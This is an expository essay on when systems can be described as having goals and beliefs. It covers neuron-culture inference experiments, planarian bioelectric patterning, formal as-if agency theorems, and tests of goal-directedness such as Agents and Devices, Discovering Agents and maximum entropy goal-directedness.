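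In one experiment, researchers stimulated rat neurons through 32 electrodes. Two hidden sources, each randomly on or off, determined the pulses. Half of the electrodes followed source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 otherwise, while the other half did the reverse. This resembles hearing two people talk at once through several microphones. Across 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2.

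Isomura and colleagues modelled the neurons with a standard equation. When it settles, the response x to a set of pulses o is

x = sig(W·o + h)

W contains the strengths of the connections, h reflects how easily the neurons fire, and sig converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The best estimate of the probability that a source is on has the same form:

probability = sig(evidence from the pulses + ln(D₁/D₀))

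D₁ and D₀ are the prior probabilities that the source is on and off, respectively. For example, a pulse from an electrode that mostly follows source 1 is seven times as likely when source 1 is on as when it is off. If the prior probability that source 1 is on is 0.5, one pulse raises the probability to 0.875. A prior of 0.2 rises to 0.64, and a prior of 0.8 rises to 0.97.

If the correspondence holds, drugs that change how easily neurons fire should act like changes in the prior. In the experiment, drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted learning, as priors of 0.8 and 0.2 did in simulations.

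Isomura and colleagues then used the first 10 sessions to predict the next 90. The predicted connection strengths differed from the estimated ones by less than 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in session 100. This goes well beyond the earlier *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018), which asked whether neurons' responses were consistent with the theory. However, Isomura and colleagues estimated the connection strengths by fitting the same kind of model to the neurons' responses, rather than measuring them directly.

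The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls this the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform Bayesian inference. But the theory works here because the neural network's cost function is mathematically equivalent to free energy, so someone who used that function and never mentioned beliefs would make the same predictions. The language of inference does make it easier to see why changing the neurons' excitability should disrupt learning.

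The experiment also does not test agency in the usual sense, because the neurons could not affect the pulses they received and so had no way to act on their surroundings. At most, the results show that the neurons formed something like beliefs about the sources.

### A flatworm with two heads

The biologist Michael Levin argues that groups of cells pursue goals when they build or repair a body. Some of the best evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues (2017) describe one set of experiments in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*.

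Durant and colleagues cut pieces from the middle of worms and briefly treated them with a chemical that blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. Most of the others grew into worms that looked normal. But when the researchers later cut these normal-looking worms in plain water, about a quarter of them grew two heads.

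The treatment had therefore changed something not visible in the worms' anatomy. The activity of several important genes looked normal too, but the pattern of voltages across the cells did not. Changing the voltages with another drug could make two-headed worms go back to growing one head.

Levin interprets the voltage pattern as a stored target shape that the cells work towards after an injury. This idea has been productive because it led researchers to look for something like a thermostat's dial, a control that would change the final shape without changing the genes or specifying what each cell should do.

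We could describe the finding without this language by saying that the tissue has more than one stable electrical state and that the treatment moved it between them. "A stored target of two heads" also fits the results poorly, because about three-quarters of the altered worms grew only one head. The altered worms behaved more like a system near the border between two basins of attraction. Still, the voltage pattern exists before the new head does and helps to determine where heads grow, so it is more like a representation of an outcome than anything in the bacterium's sensing system is.

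### Can biologists test for agency?

DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that biologists gain anything by calling organisms agents. They criticise the view that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that nobody can test such a claim. A biologist can test whether a protein helps wounds to heal by removing it, but can't remove an organism's agency and leave everything else in place. And if we infer the goal of healing from the fact that wounds usually heal, we can't use that goal to predict when healing will go wrong, as it does in some tumours.

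They say goals could explain something only if we could link them to a detectable feature of the system other than the outcome of its behaviour. They doubt we can do this without relying on natural selection.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, argues that it is a category error to treat agency as a rival to mechanistic explanations. He regards agency as a phenomenon that mechanisms produce, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular fox will chase the hare in front of it. That depends on how hungry the fox is, whether it has young to look after and how dangerous the chase would be. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how animals combine such considerations.

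Ball is right about the fox, but we can detect photosynthesis by measuring the gases that a leaf takes in and gives off, and we have no comparable measurement for agency. This can lead to mistakes. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, cannot propel themselves and mostly drift into bacteria by chance, yet Ball compares the fox to a phage and says that the phage is pursuing its prey too. Anyone who therefore expected a phage to turn and follow a fleeing bacterium would be wrong.

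Ball also accepts that it is hard to explain how we can attribute a goal to a system that never reaches it. The best answer to DiFrisco and Gawne is to test claims about particular goals, as Durant and colleagues did. They could measure the voltage pattern before any head grew, and changing the pattern changed the result. The pattern is the kind of detectable feature that DiFrisco and Gawne ask for, and finding it did not require knowing how planarians evolved.

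DiFrisco and Gawne could accept all this and say that the voltage pattern is simply a mechanism. Ball would agree that it is a mechanism, but add that biologists can look for what different mechanisms have in common, such as how a system sets its goals, ranks them and resolves conflicts between them. If what they learned from foxes helped them predict how a damaged flatworm would regrow, the word "agency" would be useful. For now, Ball offers this as an aim for a future theory.

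## Why can goals and beliefs be attributed to every system?

Before looking for what foxes and flatworms have in common as agents, we might ask when it is consistent to describe something as an agent. Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and others study this question under the name "as-if agency". They try to state the exact conditions under which a system behaves as if it had beliefs and goals, and leave open whether a true agent needs anything more. Someone who thinks a thermostat only resembles an agent can still want to know how it resembles one.

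Every system has at least one consistent description in terms of goals and beliefs, so finding one for a bacterium does not by itself show that the bacterium is special.

### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts with a machine that receives inputs and changes its internal state by a rule that may be partly random. An observer who wants to attribute beliefs to the machine must supply a model of some hidden variable and how it produces the inputs. The observer must also supply a map that assigns each internal state a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden variable.

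Together these count as an interpretation only if the beliefs follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities given new evidence. Whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and that input.

One of their examples is a counter. It stores a whole number k, adds 1 when it receives the input +1, and subtracts 1 when it receives −1. Suppose the observer's model is that someone is repeatedly tossing one of two biased coins. The first coin gives +1 on 75% of tosses and the second on 25%. If both coins are equally likely at k = 0, the counter's belief that it is the first coin has to be

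3^k / (1 + 3^k)

because each +1 is three times as likely to come from the first coin. At k = 1 the belief is 0.75. Another +1 should raise it to (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9, which is the belief that the formula assigns to k = 2.

An observer could equally well have assumed that the coins give +1 on 60% and 40% of tosses:

| Number stored | Belief in the first coin (75% and 25%) | Belief in the first coin (60% and 40%) |
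|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Both sets of beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Opening the counter would not tell us which is right, since it contains only the number.

Consistency does rule out some interpretations. If the counter jammed at 3 and ignored any further +1, neither set of beliefs would fit, because another +1 should make the first coin more likely and the counter would have no state to represent this. Whether an interpretation fits a machine is therefore a matter of fact, even though several may fit.

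The true source of the inputs doesn't affect whether beliefs can be attributed to the counter. If the inputs came from a clock that alternated between +1 and −1, the counter's beliefs about coins would be consistent but false. The map used in active inference doesn't allow such false beliefs, because it derives a system's beliefs from its actual surroundings. In the approach described here, whether a system is mistaken depends on which model the observer chose.

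Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn and the belief never changes. Some noisy machines have only trivial interpretations. Suppose that, whatever the machine's current state and input, noise could take it to any state. Bayes' rule gives only one correct belief after a given state and input, so every state the machine could move to, and therefore every state it has, must have that same belief.

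Virgo and colleagues show this for machines with a finite number of states. The result would mean that a cell whose chemistry allowed every such jump, however improbable, had no interesting beliefs. That seems too strict, and it happens because the definition requires exact updating. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate updating, but do not work them out.

### Adding goals and actions

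An agent, even in the as-if sense, needs goals as well as beliefs that it updates. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals by using a standard problem from artificial intelligence, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the state of the world is hidden from the agent, which gets only indirect signals of it. Each action earns a reward that depends on the hidden state. The best strategy is to update a belief about that state by Bayes' rule and always take the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

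On their definition, we can interpret a machine as solving a particular problem if its states have beliefs that update consistently and each state's output is the best action given that state's belief.

They show that such machines exist by building one from a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If m is 0 and the input is 1, m changes to 0.25.

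We can read m as the machine's probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2, so at m = 0 the machine is certain that the state is 2. In Sondik's problem, action 1 then makes both states equally likely, and input 1 has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. After input 1, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25.

An engineer who opened the machine would find m and the rule for changing it, but no reward, whereas the Tower of Hanoi program stored its target. Biehl and Virgo emphasise that the rewards and hidden states belong to the interpretation and need not exist physically. In an interpretation, even a machine with no outputs can have "actions" that influence an imagined world.

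### Environments with a hidden success signal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave out internal states altogether and ask what we can attribute to a system on the basis of its behaviour. They use three definitions:

- *Transducer.* Something that produces an output, possibly at random, then takes an input and becomes another transducer. This sounds circular, but it is a way of describing an endless process one step at a time.
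- *Policy.* A transducer that takes sensor values as inputs and produces actions. It covers everything the system would do, not just what it has done.
- *Teleo-environment.* An imagined environment, also a transducer, that takes actions and produces sensor values. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system never receives.

A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once. If a system's policy is optimal in this sense, we may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that teleo-environment and the goal of succeeding there, whatever its real environment is. We attribute the belief and the goal together because a teleo-environment specifies both what will happen and what counts as success.

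### Acting as if it had not yet succeeded

The hidden signal makes the attributed beliefs change in an odd way. Suppose that on the first step a system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell X from Y. In X, action A would bring another success, while in Y only action B brings success.

After the first step, B is the better choice because the goal is to succeed at least once. If the system always chooses A, it achieves this only if it succeeded on the first step, which has a probability of 0.9. If it chooses B, it has either succeeded already or succeeds now, so the probability is 1. It should therefore act as if it were in Y, even though it is nine times as likely to be in X.

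McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. Like ordinary Bayesian filtering, it updates an estimate using the system's actions and sensor values, but it also assumes that success has not happened yet. They prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, whatever the system does next will be optimal for the teleo-environment updated in this way.

To prove this, suppose an optimal policy could be improved after some sequence of events. We could then build a new policy that follows the old one up to that point and switches to the better continuation. The new policy would have a higher overall chance of success, so the old one could not have been optimal. Cases where the goal was achieved earlier don't affect this comparison, because both policies have already succeeded in them.

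We can describe the same behaviour with ordinary Bayesian updating if we change the goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* does this by counting only the first success. The system then believes, correctly, that it is probably in X, but it has nothing left to gain there. So it acts on the 10% chance that it is in Y.

This second description is closer to how we talk about people. Someone who has posted an urgent warning and can't find out whether it arrived should plan as though it had not, but we wouldn't say they believe it got lost. The system's behaviour is the same under both descriptions, so we can't use it to choose between them.

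### Which policies can a goal single out?

More than one behaviour may be optimal for the same goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves the stronger result that a policy is *uniquely* optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that the system's inputs and earlier actions fully determine its next action.

Suppose first that the policy is deterministic. We can build an environment around it that tests whether the system sticks to the policy:

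1. At every step, each possible sensor value is equally likely.
2. As long as the system has done exactly what the policy says, success has a probability of 3/4 at each step.
3. After a single departure, success never happens again.

The policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy is less likely to succeed because it has some chance of departing from this one before success. For example, a policy that always departs on its first action succeeds with probability 0.75, and one that always departs on its second succeeds with probability 0.9375. The value need not be exactly 3/4, but it must be less than 1. If success were certain on the first step, later actions would make no difference and many policies would tie.

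Now suppose the policy is random, for example because the system tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for always going left and always going right. At least one of these must be at least as high as the average, so the random policy cannot be the only optimal one.

Even a system that behaves randomly can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs. McGregor and colleagues define a "doom" environment in which every policy has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal. We can therefore attribute to any system the belief that nothing it does will help. Less pessimistic interpretations may also be possible. If we say that a bacterium is indifferent between directions when it tumbles, its random choice of direction is optimal, but so is any other choice.

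Whether a system is deterministic can depend on how we describe it. The particle with two wells moves randomly only if we treat the molecules around it as noise. If we instead count every collision as an input, the inputs determine how the particle moves, and some teleo-environment singles out its behaviour.

### What does the ball in the bowl want?

To apply the theorem to a ball, let its input each second be a gentle push left, a gentle push right or no push. Let its output be how far it moves, to the nearest millimetre. If random disturbances are too small to matter, its starting point and the pushes determine its movements, so it has a deterministic policy.

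In the testing environment, the ball is pushed at random. Each second it has a 75% chance of success, provided it has always rolled exactly as gravity, friction and the pushes dictate. If it ever moves differently, it permanently loses any further chance of success. Only the real ball's behaviour is optimal under these rules, so we can consistently attribute to the ball the belief that it must roll just as it does to keep its chance of success.

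We could build the same kind of environment for a ball rolling off a table, so the construction doesn't depend on the bottom of the bowl.

A more natural proposal is that success occurs whenever the ball is at the bottom. The real ball is optimal for this goal too, since it eventually gets there. But a ball that rolls around the bowl for a week first is also optimal, because one success is enough and there is no deadline. The sensible goal therefore allows many kinds of behaviour, while the absurd one allows only what the ball actually does, so we can't identify the best attribution by asking which one fixes the behaviour most precisely.

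McGregor and colleagues describe their theorem as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". It implies that checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some task cannot distinguish agents from other systems. Every deterministic system would pass this test, and so would every random one if ties were allowed.

### Is this any worse than the problem with utility?

Economists know that one set of preferences has several numerical representations. In the best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a person ranks lotteries over possible outcomes. If the ranking meets certain conditions, some utility function represents it, meaning that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

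We can multiply that utility function by any positive number and add any constant, but no other change is permissible. For example, utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for three outcomes could become 32, 41 and 50, just as we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. On both scales, the person is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and tossing a fair coin for the best or the worst.

Teleo-environments are not related so simply. "Be at the bottom" and "never depart from this exact path" can both be attributed to the ball, but no change of scale turns one into the other.

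Von Neumann and Morgenstern also start with more information, because they take the person's preferences as given. McGregor and colleagues start with behaviour, from which we can infer preferences only if we already know the beliefs behind it, and vice versa. Someone who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade.

### What the framework leaves out

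McGregor and colleagues point out that they have no way to say which permissible attributions are better or more natural. They suspect that saying a real agent believes it must do exactly what it does would rarely, if ever, help to explain its behaviour. The framework also covers only one form of goal, succeeding at least once, and only a single agent acting in discrete steps.

Teleo-environments cannot distinguish between beliefs that describe the same facts in different ways. A person may know there are seven biscuits in a jar without having noticed that the square of that number is 49. Attributing a teleo-environment to a system means that the system behaves consistently with certain beliefs, not that it thinks about them.

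This makes the framework unsuitable for identifying intentions in the usual sense. An enormous table could list the right move for every situation in the Tower of Hanoi. If its moves always matched the planning program's, the two would have the same policy, and so the same permissible beliefs and goals. But only the program would represent its target and use it to work out a move.

### The absent-minded driver

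McGregor and colleagues think that bounded rationality, the study of decision-making with limited resources, may help separate good attributions from bad ones. We would compare a policy only with those that a system with the same limitations could follow, rather than with every other policy.

They adapt a well-known puzzle about a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. The driver needs to take the second exit but has no memory, so they can't tell whether they have already passed one. A driver who always continues never gets home, and one who always turns off leaves at the first exit. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is

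p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver with no memory, although it could never be the only optimal one among all policies.

Once we know the driver is forgetful, we can also treat how often they turn off as evidence of where they are trying to go, within this family of goals. If home were at the third exit, for example, the chance of success would be p²(1 − p), and the best driver would continue with probability 2/3.

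Attributing beliefs becomes harder, though. After the driver passes the first exit, value-laden filtering would give them the belief that they are at the second, so they should turn off for certain. Instead, they toss the coin again, because they have no memory to keep that belief in.

With bounded rationality, the observer also has to choose which alternatives were open to the system. If a ball could not have moved in any other way, its motion is optimal for every goal, because there are no alternatives to compare it with. To use this approach, we need an independent reason to say what a system could have done. For the driver, that reason is a fact about memory, and we would have to look inside the driver to establish it.

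### Must a good regulator have a model?

In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant seemed to show that some systems must contain a model. Their paper was titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", by which they meant, roughly, that the regulator behaves like a simplified version of what it regulates. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the 1970 proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex.

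Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to every good regulator, but it uses a different notion of model. An observer first decides which combined states of the system and its surroundings are acceptable. The system is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combined states that the system and its surroundings never leave once they enter it.

A thermostat controls the heater in a room that warms by 1°C each minute when the heater is on and cools by 1°C each minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21°C and on at 19°C, and the observer accepts any temperature from 19°C to 21°C. Starting with the heater on at 19°C, the system repeats four combinations: on at 19°C, on at 20°C, off at 21°C and off at 20°C. It never leaves this set, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

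We can now use the set to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, we say the thermostat believes that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and when it is off, 20°C or 21°C. These beliefs update consistently. If the heater is on and the room is at 19°C or 20°C, the room will be at 20°C or 21°C a minute later. A reading of 21°C rules out 20°C and switches the heater off, and the thermostat then considers 21°C possible, as it should. A reading of 20°C leaves the heater on, and the thermostat again considers both 19°C and 20°C possible. It has lost some of the information it gained, which the definition allows.

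The general proof is short because the two descriptions match point by point. The system never leaves the set, so the true state of its surroundings is always among those it believes possible. The system also always believes that its goal is satisfied, because the set contains only acceptable combinations.

The beliefs therefore depend on which temperatures the observer decides to accept. If the observer also accepts 18°C and 22°C, the beliefs attributed to the thermostat can cover wider ranges: 18°C to 21°C when the heater is on, and 19°C to 22°C when it is off. The beliefs become vaguer even though the thermostat has not changed.

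The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the door is in one of the positions it stays in. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change as they questioned witnesses and ruled out suspects. Because a model can be as trivial as the doorstop's, they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that engineers should always design a regulator by first building a model.

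*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) gave a similar result earlier, but assumed that a controller can fully observe what it controls, which an organism usually can't. The newer theorem drops this assumption. It also applies to systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature within limits. Such an animal can be a good regulator only if we can interpret it as having a model of its surroundings, though the model may be trivial.

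Virgo and colleagues say that an observer always has to choose where the system's boundary lies, what the system is trying to do and how it is doing it. They suggest that numerical measures might show some choices to be better than others. We could also base one of these choices on biology, by accepting exactly those states in which the system still exists. But as Ashby's mouse example showed, deciding which states those are may require another choice.

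## Which formal tests separate agents from other stable systems?

The theorem about teleo-environments showed that every deterministic system fits some goal perfectly, so a test for agency must require more than a good fit. Researchers have tried comparing goals with rival explanations of the same behaviour, changing what a system's actions do, and measuring how much a goal improves predictions. These tests give different results for the ball, the thermostat and the bacterium, and each result depends partly on choices the modeller makes beforehand.

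### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns two of Dennett's stances into rival hypotheses about a system. The system is either a device, described by a rule that gives its outputs for each series of inputs, or an agent, described by a goal from which we work out its outputs. An observer calculates how probable each hypothesis makes the recorded behaviour, averaging over many possible rules or goals, and then applies Bayes' rule.

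Suppose a record has a probability of 2⁻¹² under the agent hypothesis and 2⁻²⁰ under the device hypothesis. An observer who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would favour an agent by 2⁸, or 256, to 1. An observer who initially thought a device 1,000 times as likely would still favour a device, by about 4 to 1, but a longer record would usually lead both observers to the same conclusion.

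A falling stone is a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The same goes for the ball in the bowl. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead is purely reactive, but it counts as an agent because "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than its rule, which is a huge list of numbers.

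Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis has four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allows for occasional mistakes. The device hypothesis predicts each move from the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. In these results, lower numbers mean better predictions:

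| What the triangle did | Device (−ln probability) | Agent (−ln probability) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
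| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The slow route still counts as evidence of a goal because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only if the agent hypothesis allows goals to change. If it doesn't, the triangle's score is 92.1 and the device hypothesis wins.

For the random triangle, giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. The test still gives a 92% probability of a device because it assumes that one of the two hypotheses is right. Similarly, a high probability of agency may only mean that the observer considered poor device hypotheses.

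The test is not trivial because it allows only a limited set of goals. The four balloon goals do not include "never depart from this exact path". Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that considers all computable rules and goals, and halves a candidate's prior probability for each extra bit in its description. Following the exact path then has a very low prior probability as a goal, because describing it means describing every step.

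But a device's rule can also include a general-purpose planner, so the agent hypothesis's advantage can never exceed the penalty for describing that planner. Penalising slow computations as well as long descriptions removes this limit, but if the speed penalty applies to planning by devices and not by agents, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. Nothing about the triangle determines how large the penalty should be, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

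Whether a bacterium counts as an agent depends on which devices we allow. The rule "tumble less often when the sugar has been increasing" is short and predicts both the speed and direction of the cell's drift. But it requires a few seconds of memory, and the devices in the grid store only their last move. If we allow only those devices, "it wants to reach the sugar" might be the better description.

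### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. If we look only at what the rock does, it stops the water as well as something that was trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to *Agents and Devices* in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

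The test uses causal graphs, which have an arrow from one variable to another when the first directly affects the second. In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Its choice affects its position, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose to go only 75% of the time. Its position affects whether it gets the cheese, which is on the right with 90% probability.

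A *mechanised* causal graph adds a mechanism for each variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

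and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, so that it is on the right only 10% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that learns this over repeated trials will start going left. The graph then gets an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

Two further experiments show what the mouse is adapting for. In the first, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, so it no longer has a reason to respond to where the cheese is. If it stops responding, its earlier changes depended on the consequences of its choice. In the second, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so it should also stop responding to the ice. That would show that its position was only a means to its goal of getting the cheese.

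The ball fails this test. Reshaping the bowl changes where the ball rolls, but the ball follows the slope beneath it regardless of where that leads. If someone cut a hole further down, the ball would still roll into it.

A thermostat also fails the test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat and the process that created it together are. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

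When a system passes one of these tests, we need to ask what adapted. Suppose someone puts poison wherever there is sugar. A single bacterium would probably keep swimming towards the sugar, because its sensing system responds to the sugar's concentration rather than its effect on the cell. Over many generations, mutants that avoid sugar might take over. The lineage would then have adapted, although no individual cell had changed its policy.

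Selection by stability can produce the same pattern. If a change in the seawater made hard pebbles wear away faster than soft ones, the beach would end up with mostly soft pebbles. If hardness stopped affecting how fast pebbles wear, the mix would stop responding to such changes. The mix therefore depends on the consequences of being hard, just as the mouse's rule depends on the consequences of going right. Even a beach looks like an agent if we include the process that created it, which is a good reason to distinguish a system from its creation process.

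Ashby's homeostat adapts by itself when someone reverses its connections. But it finds its new settings at random, so a system can adapt in the required way without representing the outcome.

The modeller has to choose the variables, decide which of them are mechanisms, and be able to change each one. If the graph leaves out the cheese, the method labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. A common design for learning programs has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts rewards. These count as two agents in a detailed graph but one in a coarser graph. The method also merges agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot that helps them, so it would struggle to tell whether a flatworm regrowing its head is one agent or a large group of cells.

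### How much does a goal improve predictions?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the method in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only if the causal graph includes mechanisms, and we can model the same mouse with or without them. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses an ordinary causal graph and gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer.

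To calculate it, we choose a decision and a utility function, and predict each option with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility)

where β measures how reliably the system picks the better option. This is the Boltzmann formula again. We use whichever β predicts the system's decisions best, so that an agent can be clumsy and still have a goal. The score is how much better these predictions are, on average, than giving every option the same probability:

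MEG = average of [ln(predicted probability) − ln(1/number of options)]

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. A mouse that moves at random scores zero.

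Multiplying all the utilities by the same number or adding a constant to them doesn't change a system's score. A system always scores zero for a utility function whose value it cannot affect, such as one that depends only on whether the sun rises.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a player tries to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the player one extra square towards the cliff. A player that always made the best move scored 37.8 for the goal of the game, but one that moved at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4. With 50% random moves, the score fell to 0.20. The steep drop probably has to do with the model giving disastrous mistakes a lower probability than harmless ones, whereas a player that errs at random makes both equally often.

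They also searched for the utility function over positions that best predicted the player's behaviour. The players that moved at random 10% and 50% of the time then scored 26.1 and 2.9. Searching for the goal made the players look far more goal-directed than fixing it in advance did.

A second experiment made the game easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The best player's score for the goal of the game fell from 37.8 to 16.8 with three squares and 18.9 with four, since doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The goals found by a search still scored between 32 and 35, because the player always headed for the nearest target squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal. The search can miss higher-scoring goals, though. With one target square, it found a goal that scored only 34.3, while the goal of the game scored 37.8.

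If we allow every utility function over a system's own actions, any deterministic system gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only utility functions over other variables, such as positions. But a ball rolling in a bowl still scores one bit per move if we say that it can move left or right each second and that its target is the bottom. If we say that it has only one option, it scores ln 1 = 0. A thermostat also scores one bit per decision if we treat it as choosing between on and off.

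The bacterium does much worse. Suppose that each second it keeps running with probability 90% if the sugar is increasing and 80% if it is decreasing. Suppose the two situations are equally common, and the better choice, running when sugar increases and tumbling when it decreases, brings the same benefit in each. The bacterium then makes the better choice (90% + 20%)/2 = 55% of the time, which gives a score of about 0.007 bits per decision. A utility function that also penalised tumbling would predict the cell better, but the penalty would be a preference about the cell's own actions.

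### Where the tests disagree

| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Device | Not an agent | One bit per move, if it has two options |
| Candle flame | Device | Not an agent | No score until we specify its options |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Only together with its designers | One bit per decision |
| Bacterium | Depends on how much devices can remember | Probably only together with its evolution | About 0.007 bits per decision in the example |

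Both tests are easy to apply to a candle flame. A short rule about heat, wax and air predicts what the flame does, and the flame would keep drawing in air even if the air had started to put it out.

Oddly, the ball scores much higher on MEG than the bacterium. MEG compares a goal only with random guessing, and the ball's motion is not random. Gravity explains that motion at least as well as a goal does, but MEG leaves gravity out of the comparison. *Agents and Devices* compares a goal with other explanations, so it gives a more sensible answer for the ball.

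MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations in which we observed the system. They suggest also measuring behaviour after interventions, as *Discovering Agents* does. Simply blocking the path would distinguish a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl from a mouse seeking cheese. The ball would stop behind a ridge, while the mouse would walk round a wall to reach the cheese.

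All three tests still depend on an observer to choose the variables, options, goals or priors. Once we have fixed those choices, we can find out by experiment whether a mouse changes its rule when the cheese moves, so not every result is arbitrary.

### Objections and newer tests

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. Since nothing it does affects whether it gets any, its MEG is zero however carefully it searches. The cat waiting beside an empty mousehole poses the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means only that evidence of a goal is lacking, but we would still need another way to recognise what the mouse is doing.

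It is harder to decide how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Someone who wins a tennis match might have wanted to win by a certain margin. We can rule out some possibilities by swapping the cheese for another piece, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but the fit can still be a fact about the system. For example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time is more predictable, given the goal of reaching the cheese, than one that does so 60% of the time.

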